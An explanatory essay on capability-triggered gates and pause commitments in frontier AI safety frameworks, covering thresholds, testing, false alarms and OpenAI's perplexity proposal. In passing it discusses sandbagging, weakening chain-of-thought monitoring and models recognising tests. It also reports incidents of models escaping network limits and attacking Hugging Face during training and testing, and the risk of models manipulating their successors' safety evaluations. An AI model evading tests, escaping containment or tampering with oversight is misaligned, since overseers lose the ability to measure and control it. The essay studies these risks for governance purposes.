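# Capability-triggered deployment gates and pause commitments for AI: how they are designed and who bears the cost of delay

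## What is a capability-triggered gate?

A capability-triggered gate is a rule that stops an AI developer from training a model further, using it in-house, or releasing it once tests show that the model has a dangerous ability or fail to rule one out. The developer may proceed once it has put specified safeguards in place, such as filters against misuse, monitoring of users, or protection of the model against theft. The halt until then is called a pause, which can be brief or can last indefinitely if nobody yet knows how to build the safeguards.

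Most gates are voluntary promises that companies have published. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Parts of the idea now appear in public rules, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53.

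The central promise in the company policies is called an "if-then commitment". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out its form in a primer published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in September 2024: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. This formula leaves many details open, and a working gate has to specify seven things: the step it guards, the event that closes it (the trigger), the test that produces that event, the level of ability that counts as dangerous (the capability threshold), the safeguards that reopen it, the default while it is unknown whether the model has crossed the threshold, and who decides.

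### One gate, taken apart

Karnofsky's primer focuses on one risk, that a language model could act as an expert adviser to someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and even fewer would want to. A model that could replace the expert would make that expertise available to anyone with access to the model. Karnofsky did not copy the example from any company's policy, so it is free of the commercial and legal considerations that shape those policies.

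He sets the threshold at the ability to coach a malicious actor interactively until that actor has a substantial chance, something like more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. He leaves the meaning of "catastrophically damaging" open, but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one point of reference. These details matter because a model might raise a trained biologist's chance above 10 percent long before it could do the same for a novice.

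Nobody can run the test that would settle the matter. It would give determined amateurs the model, basic equipment and a search engine, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Karnofsky lists substitutes, starting with those closest to this ideal. The closest is a laboratory trial of the hardest steps using a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is expensive and slow. In another design, a human expert plays a future model and advises novices over Slack. This doesn't test any particular model, but it shows where novices get stuck, and the transcripts can be used to develop automated tests. The cheapest substitutes are sets of chemistry and biology questions, which were the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote. They are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be a good weapons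 adviser, but passing doesn't show that a model would be one.

No usable test measures the threshold directly, so in practice the trigger is a score on one of the easier tests. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with safeguards required when results suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. A score set short of the threshold in this way is a warning line.

The gate in Karnofsky's example applies to both deploying a model and storing it. A model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone who obtains a copy of them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot protect the weights should therefore not even store such a model, and Karnofsky concludes that it would probably have to stop further development as soon as warning signs appear.

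Karnofsky defines the safeguards by their result and leaves the method to the developer. They must reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice, and they must make a terrorist group highly unlikely to get the weights. A red team, meaning testers who attack the safeguards, can certify the user-facing protections by trying and failing to break them. For the weights, he points to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on how much security is needed against each class of thief. The first requirement was hard to meet in 2024 because users could still "jailbreak" models, that is, get around their restrictions through prompting. Karnofsky saw no guarantee of a solution within any particular time, so a gate that closed that year might have stayed closed for a long time.

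The example is least detailed about the default, meaning what a developer does when test results are inconclusive. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, since better prompting, extra training or new tools may reveal what they missed. A high score can also mislead if the model has merely memorised similar problems. The buffer covers a model that looks close to the threshold, but not results that could be read either way. Magic, a company that builds coding models, has a stricter default in its policy, one of twelve excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If Magic's models pass a set score on coding benchmarks before the company has adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it will halt development until the tests are ready.

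Karnofsky does not say who should make the decision, either. He discusses boards of directors, outside auditors and, later on, regulators as checks on whoever does. Companies are more specific. According to the policies METR collected, OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision after hearing from an internal safety group. Naver, the South Korean internet company, leaves it to the board or its risk committee, and Cohere to its chief scientist.

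### Conditional pauses, moratoriums and compute caps

Under a capability-triggered pause, work continues until a test result gives reason to stop. An unconditional moratorium stops work from a set date, regardless of test results. A compute cap, often used to enforce a moratorium, forbids any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. A major advantage is that an inspector can apply the cap before the run begins, when there is no model to test. But computation is a rough proxy for danger, and as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less of it, so the cap has to keep falling to have the same effect.

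Company policies use computation only to decide when to test. In the passage of Anthropic's first policy that Karnofsky quotes, the company commits to testing again at every fourfold increase in "effective compute". An increase of that size does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop.

The argument for conditional pauses took shape in the autumn of 2023, while other campaigners wanted frontier development to stop at once. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) based its case largely on broad appeal. People who fear a catastrophe and people who think the worry premature can both accept a rule that halts development where tests find danger and otherwise lets it continue. The rule gives early safeguards to those who expect danger soon, and sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from that October, named the idea "evaluation-gated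 scaling" and faulted pause campaigners for having no coherent policy position. A later pause also gives safety researchers stronger models to study, and companies do not have to give up anything they already do before the gate closes.

The main objection is that a gate depends entirely on its tests, because it does nothing if they miss the capability. METR itself added the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" It also admitted that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. Laws and treaties also take years to negotiate, so governments that begin only when a test detects the capability may well finish too late.

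Some readers worried that METR was presenting conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, if one "could be achieved globally and reliably". METR edited its page within a month to address the objection, and noted that its own staff disagreed about pauses. Much of the dispute depends on whether such a pause could be achieved. A single company could adopt a gate on its own, while a reliable global pause needed the agreement of rival companies and states. The objection is therefore a strong argument against relying on gates alone, but a much weaker one against having them.

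### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic (2023) put version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect on 19 September, a week before METR published its own account of the framework. Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals, as METR was then called, with originating the framework. The policy borrows its structure from the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level pairs a description of what a model can do with the precautions it requires. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, described level 3, and promised to define the tests for level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model. It also promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to comply with the policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the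 most notable aspect of the policy.

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It had four risk levels, and reaching either of the top two, High or Critical, closed a gate. Google DeepMind's framework followed in the first half of 2024. It listed the capabilities that would call for safeguards and the safeguards that could be used, but left the choice of safeguards for each capability to be decided case by case.

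In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in 2025. The commitments use risk thresholds, which limit the risk of harm a model may pose, whereas earlier company policies had mostly described models' abilities. The signatories agreed, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

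METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three policies that existed that August. By the December 2025 edition, four more companies had signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and twelve in total had published policies. METR checked those twelve policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies that include it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
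| Accountability measures | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Every company promises safeguards, but fewer promise to halt deployment or development. Based on a cross-check of METR's lists, only six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) combine capability thresholds with conditions for halting both. Cohere has neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting deployment or development.

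Even these counts somewhat overstate the policies' strength, because METR recorded whether a provision was present and did not grade how strong it was. NVIDIA is counted under halting development because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Microsoft is counted the same way, though it commits outright to pausing development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. The passage METR cites for OpenAI under halting deployment lets the company's leadership accept whatever risk remains. The edition is also out of date, since it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with a "comprehensive rewrite", according to the version history that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

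Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the looseness of the early frameworks by likening them to a "minimum viable product", a rough first release that a software company puts out to learn from. He suggested that critics watch how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. The comparison fairly describes how the policies came about. But because companies can use the freedom to revise their commitments to loosen them as well as improve them, outsiders cannot treat any one version as a lasting promise.

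### The three steps that gates guard

A gate can apply at any of three stages: training, internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems) and external deployment (release to customers or the public). The early policies focused mostly on external deployment. Under OpenAI's first framework, for example, the company could not release a model that still rated High after safeguards, but it could continue developing it; only a Critical rating required development to stop.

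Companies placed the gate at release mainly because of the danger they had in mind. In the weapons case, the threat is a customer, who needs a released product. Release is also a convenient point for a gate because it has a date, requires someone's approval, and is visible to outsiders, whereas in-house use can begin quietly during training. Risks that arise before release, such as theft of the weights or a model acting on its own, seemed to belong to later systems. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not believe "merely possessing today's models" posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

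Early proposals also covered steps other than release. METR's 2023 page said that a developer unable to prevent weapons misuse should refrain from deploying the model, "including internally". Anthropic's first policy separated "deployment risks", which come from using a model and include misuse by the company's own staff, from "containment risks", which come from having the model at all. Its examples of containment risks were a stolen model that helps someone make weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes during internal use, neither of which a gate on release addresses.

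Gates on training are harder to place because an ability may appear only after much of the training is done. The policies therefore tend to restrict training of the next model. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, as excerpted by METR, if the company has a model it cannot yet secure to the required standard, it must not train another of equal or greater ability. It monitors new models during pretraining, the long first phase of training, and pauses if one matches the existing model's ability.

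Gates on internal deployment have become more common as companies have begun to worry about models that speed up AI research, since a developer can use such a model without releasing it. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a step is safe enough to take, before the external release of a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. It asks for the same approval before large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research. The second version of OpenAI's framework covers some agents that are used only inside the company, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability.

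As written, the public rules go further. Signatories of the EU code commit to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risks before extensive internal use, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. These provisions require a company to report what it has found, but they set no level of danger at which it must stop.

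## Where should the threshold lie, and what should it measure?

A gate can be triggered by any of four measures: the computation used to train a model, the size of the company that trained it, what the model can do, and how much risk it adds to the world. The measures that are easiest to apply are the poorest guides to harm. Anyone with a developer's records can calculate the computation used, but a huge training run may produce a harmless model. Risk estimates address harm directly, but they are still very unreliable.

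| What the trigger measures | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs, even before there is a model to test | Dangerous models that were cheap to train, and ability gained from better tools |
| Company size | Developers rich enough to build the most advanced models | Small developers, and copies of a model in other hands |
| Measured ability | Models that do well on tests for a known danger | Dangers without a test, and ability that testers fail to draw out |
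| Estimated risk | Dangerous combinations of ability, attackers and weak safeguards | Routes to harm that the estimate leaves out |

### Training compute and company size

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, support using compute this way to pick out models for closer scrutiny. They oppose using it to decide whether a model may go ahead, because compute is an even rougher guide to risk than capability is.

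Anthropic (2026) added a company-size test to the compute threshold in a legislative proposal it published in June, mainly for the US federal government. The proposed duties would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that trained a model with ten times the threshold compute would therefore be exempt if it earned $300 million and spent $900 million on research that year.

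Leaving out small firms spares them the cost of compliance, and it is safe as long as dangerous models remain expensive to build. Anthropic concedes that they may become cheaper, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halved every year. A model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2029, well below the threshold but just as dangerous. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, which would help with this problem. A review would help less with stolen models, because a group that steals a model's weights may earn nothing from AI and spend very little on it, yet have a model as capable as the developer's. The proposal relies on separate security duties to address that danger.

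In Anthropic's proposal, crossing the compute and money thresholds obliges a company to test its models, publish the results and admit outside evaluators, but doesn't by itself stop development or deployment. The proposal offers lawmakers several ways to block unsafe models. Under one, an agency could seek to prohibit further deployments if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm even with safeguards running. The thresholds are easy to check, but the proposal gives no number for the level of risk that would justify stopping a company, so that decision rests on judgement.

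### Measured ability: OpenAI's High and Critical

Most company policies use a model's capabilities to trigger their gates. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at Critical could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm here means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

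| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
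| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Under the framework, a model at High must have safeguards before release, and OpenAI must protect it against theft during development. For self-improvement, theft protection is the only specific requirement at High. A model at Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

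OpenAI gives a capability its own thresholds only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The requirement that a risk be measurable is awkward, since some of the worrying abilities are hard to test. OpenAI studies "sandbagging", a model's deliberate underperformance in tests, but has set no thresholds for it. It also studies help with nuclear weapons without setting thresholds, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

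The definitions also depend on words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and objected to its emphasis on automation, since a model might make human hackers far more effective long before it replaced them. The commentary also called the Critical threshold "extremely high", but a model reached it in less than a year and a half. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model.

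OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was still rewriting it in August. The table uses the April 2025 definitions.

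Companies that fear the same danger can set different thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, sets its threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. That means doubling the speed of progress, while OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold increase. The baselines differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a model that tripled the pace of research could cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's speed criterion. OpenAI explains its threshold as the point at which its oversight could no longer keep up with new risks, but nobody has measured where that point is.

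Anthropic's list also has a threshold for sabotage that depends partly on how people use a model. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. The same model could therefore cross the threshold at one company but not at another. Ability is only part of what makes a model dangerous, which is the main reason for trying to measure risk directly.

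### Estimated risk

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI give an example of a risk threshold under which a model must not raise, by more than a given number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They criticise companies for asking mostly whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, not how likely that is. A threshold set that way can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

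Older industries have used numerical risk limits for decades. US aviation guidance holds that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

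To turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold, a developer needs a risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to harm. The developer then looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. To take invented numbers, suppose ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI. A regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.02 expected attacks a year, or one every fifty years. If all ten groups use the model, it reaches the limit when it raises each group's chance to 0.3 percent, because ten attempts at an extra 0.2 percentage points each add 0.02 expected attacks. If safeguards keep nine of the groups from getting any help, the model can be much more capable, reaching the limit only when it raises the remaining group's chance to 2.1 percent. With a hundred groups and no safeguards, it reaches the limit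 when it raises each group's chance to 0.12 percent.

The example also shows that Karnofsky's threshold of a 10 percent chance of success for a novice leaves out how many novices would try. Whether 10 percent is too high depends on that number, which is not a property of the model.

Koessler and colleagues see other advantages in risk thresholds. A limit in deaths or dollars can be equally strict for cyberattacks and pathogens, whereas separate capability thresholds may tolerate far more risk in one field than in the other. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder for a company's managers to decide after testing that whatever they found is acceptable. Regulators can set a limit without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date.

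However, risk estimates are poor, and a general-purpose technology has more routes to harm than anyone can model. In the invented example, raising the number of groups from ten to a hundred cut the permitted increase in each group's chance of success by a factor of ten, and there is no good record of how many such groups exist. A company that must stay below a risk threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Someone also has to decide how much harm to accept in return for the benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think a regulator can make that decision most legitimately.

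They conclude that companies should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to proceed. This seems right for now, because companies would have to argue openly about how much harm is tolerable, while the decision to pause would still depend on capabilities that testers can look for.

### From a description to a test score

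A developer has to translate a capability threshold, which is written in words, into tests that produce numbers. It starts with a threat model, which describes who would do the harm, how, and which part of the work the AI would take over. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns novices and known threats, so its tests have to measure whether a model supplies what novices lack. Nobody can test the full scenario, so the developer next chooses proxy tasks. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and tests whether a model can supply critical information at each, such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online.

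Testers then have to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings and with the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. If the company plans to release the weights, the testers should also give the model extra training, because outsiders will. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities. If a model appears to be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, its framework calls for a method that overcomes this or a cautious estimate of what the model could have scored.

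Finally, the developer sets the warning line. OpenAI calls its warning lines "indicative thresholds" and sets them in advance for its automated tests. When a model passes one, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with other evidence. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. Google DeepMind also uses early-warning tests and describes applying safeguards before a model reaches one of its thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025).

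Anthropic promised in 2023 to fix such details ahead of time but has found that hard to do. In version 3.0 of its policy, it admits that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It now recommends that any developer near a threshold make a strong argument that its models are safe, but it leaves the form of the evidence open. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback, which is that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The policy still describes the thresholds, and people must decide case by case whether a model meets them.

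### Missed dangers and false alarms

A lower threshold catches more dangerous models but also holds back more safe ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous and a developer can choose between two thresholds on the same test. The lower threshold flags 95 percent of dangerous models and 30 percent of safe ones. The higher threshold flags 70 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones.

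| Out of 1,000 models | Strict cut | Lax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models held | 95 | 70 |
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 30 |
| Safe models held without need | 270 | 45 |
| Safe models let through | 630 | 855 |

The strict threshold stops 25 more dangerous models than the lax one, but it also needlessly holds 225 more safe ones. That is nine more safe models held for each additional dangerous one stopped, so the strict threshold is better only if missing a dangerous model does more than nine times as much harm as needlessly holding a safe one.

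In general, the break-even ratio is the increase in the false-alarm rate divided by the increase in the detection rate, multiplied by the odds that a model is safe. Here both rates rise by 25 percentage points and the odds are nine to one, so the ratio is 9. It would be 99 if one model in a hundred were dangerous, and 1 if half were. The right cut-off therefore changes as models improve, because a strict one is much easier to justify for models that are probably close to the threshold than for models that are almost certainly harmless.

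Holding every model would catch the five dangerous ones that the strict cut misses but add 630 unneeded holds, so it is better than the strict cut only if a miss does more than 126 times as much harm as an unneeded hold. Having no gate is better than the lax cut only if a miss does less than about two-thirds as much harm as an unneeded hold.

Most dangerous models that slip through may never cause a catastrophe, so the expected cost of a miss is the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the missed model causes one. If a missed model has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in harm, which would count as severe under OpenAI's definition, the expected cost of the miss is $2 billion. The strict threshold is then worthwhile if an unneeded hold costs less than about $220 million. At a 10 percent chance, that limit rises to $2.2 billion. A developer pays for much of the hold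 itself, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so if it counts only its own losses, it will choose a laxer threshold than the public would.

False alarms also affect how seriously people take the test. Only 95 of the 365 models that the strict cut flags are dangerous, about one in four, compared with about six in ten of those that the lax cut flags. OpenAI's two-step procedure is a sensible response. A strict automated test can send many models to a deep dive, and only those that the deep dive also flags have to wait for new safeguards. For most safe models, a false alarm then delays release by the time the deep dive takes. This depends on the deep dive being much better than the automated test at telling safe models from dangerous ones.

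### How an independent study graded the companies

To choose sensibly between a strict and a lax threshold, a company must first decide how much risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that hardly any company has published such a decision in usable form. The study was conducted by SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. It assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The team scored each company on every criterion and gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

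Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice of all twelve combined |
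|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues assess thresholds mainly under risk analysis, where even the companies' best practices combined score only 39 percent. They wanted each company to state the maximum risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and then translate that limit into pairs of measurable conditions: if a test result reaches one level, the safeguards must perform at another. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining the risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any checkable condition. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, which is a serious gap in policies built around testing for a fixed list of dangers.

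The percentages deserve some caution. The criteria follow a 2025 paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so the team in effect marked companies against SaferAI's own idea of a good framework. The team used judgement in scoring and graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. It also acknowledges that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The finding about acceptable risk is more reliable than the overall ranking, because anyone can check whether a framework gives a limit.

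Vague thresholds now also matter in law. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Proving that a company ignored a threshold would be difficult if its policy doesn't make clear when a model crosses it.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Companies cannot easily agree on a common limit when their thresholds differ in wording and level. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a single scale based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would publish their models' perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it.

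A language model learns first by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across an enormous body of text. This phase is called pretraining. To measure perplexity, testers give the model text that was kept out of its training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

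log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token N)]

Lower scores mean better predictions. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent. Scores of 0.76 and 0.69 correspond to about 47 percent and 50 percent.

Pachocki reports that GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, the text the company currently uses for this measurement. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. He expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, and nobody predicted the earlier ones from the scores.

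Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go beyond a first limit, set by perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported that he gave neither a number nor a date for the first limit.

The milestone concerns monitoring because current methods are getting weaker. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use automated monitors to check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. In a separate statement on common standards, OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, so the conditions for passing the first threshold should focus on "monitorability". Pachocki expects the main methods of checking a model's behaviour to weaken further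 and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested. He suggests a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as one milestone.

Another reason to choose a general safeguard is that nobody can prepare a specific filter for the unknown abilities that may appear at a perplexity limit. Good monitoring would at least give the developer a chance to notice what the model is doing. In Karnofsky's weapons example, by contrast, the developer knows what the dangerous ability is and can build filters against it. OpenAI also argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

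Perplexity also avoids part of the elicitation problem, because pretraining directly improves prediction and testers do not have to elicit it. But Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, and outside reactions suggest that some are serious.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company uses its own training data and test text, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft made a direct comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission. It reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the two companies divide text the same way, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the access to OpenAI's test text a special case. In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, he suggested that the industry might need to measure prediction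 per byte of text instead.

Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Lower scores have so far coincided with new abilities, but a regulator cannot tell from the score whether a model can design a pathogen. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers also object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

Perplexity's most damaging weakness is that it leaves out progress made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit just beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have made nearly all of its progress up to late 2025 without reaching it.

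Pachocki also concedes that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero. As models approach the unknown minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability, so a limit would require very precise measurement. Pachocki expects the next big changes within a range only 0.02 wide, and thezvi notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text to test on.

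Perplexity would make a better filter than training compute. If a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain, it can build a stronger model with the same compute, and the improvement will appear in the perplexity score. But perplexity is a poor replacement for tests of specific dangers, and OpenAI proposes it only "alongside other evaluations". A developer could check the score throughout pretraining and stop a run when it reached the limit. Unless the agreement also covered later training, however, the developer could keep making the model more capable without changing the score.

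## When should the tests be run?

Developers can measure perplexity at any point in pretraining, but most tests for dangerous abilities need a model that can follow instructions and use tools, which it learns to do well only later. Testing just before release gives better evidence because it lets developers examine something close to the finished product, but it is too late to prevent earlier theft or harm inside the company. Developers therefore test more than once, and they have to decide how often, how far below the threshold to set the warning line, and how long to wait before using a new model.

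### What a test can still prevent

Before a training run there is no model to test, so developers can only forecast what it will do from what the last model could do and how much more computation the next one will use. The forecast may be badly wrong, but acting on it costs little because the company has not yet paid for the run. The company can also improve its security before there is anything to steal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law require risk assessments. According to Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese outlet, companies would have to do them when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it.

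During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can test each one. If a checkpoint does worryingly well, they can stop training before the model gains more ability, or tighten the security around it. But a model can do harm during training, because in much of the later training it practises tasks by taking actions. On 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the company's network settings and gained limited access to the internet, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

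Testing carries the same danger. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI concluded that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Developers therefore have to contain a model before they test it, in case it has the ability they are looking for.

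Testing a model before internal deployment, when employees have not yet given it access to their code, their messages and the company's infrastructure, can prevent leaks and sabotage. It is also the last chance to stop the model from speeding up AI research. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic also warns that models in wide use inside an AI company might manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. This is a strong reason to test before internal use rather than wait until release, because a model that already helps run the company's tests could spoil later ones.

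Tests run just before external deployment provide the best evidence, because testers can examine the final model together with its safeguards. They can still prevent misuse by customers, including the weapons advice in Karnofsky's example. But stopping is hardest at this point, because the company has already paid for the model and customers may be waiting for it.

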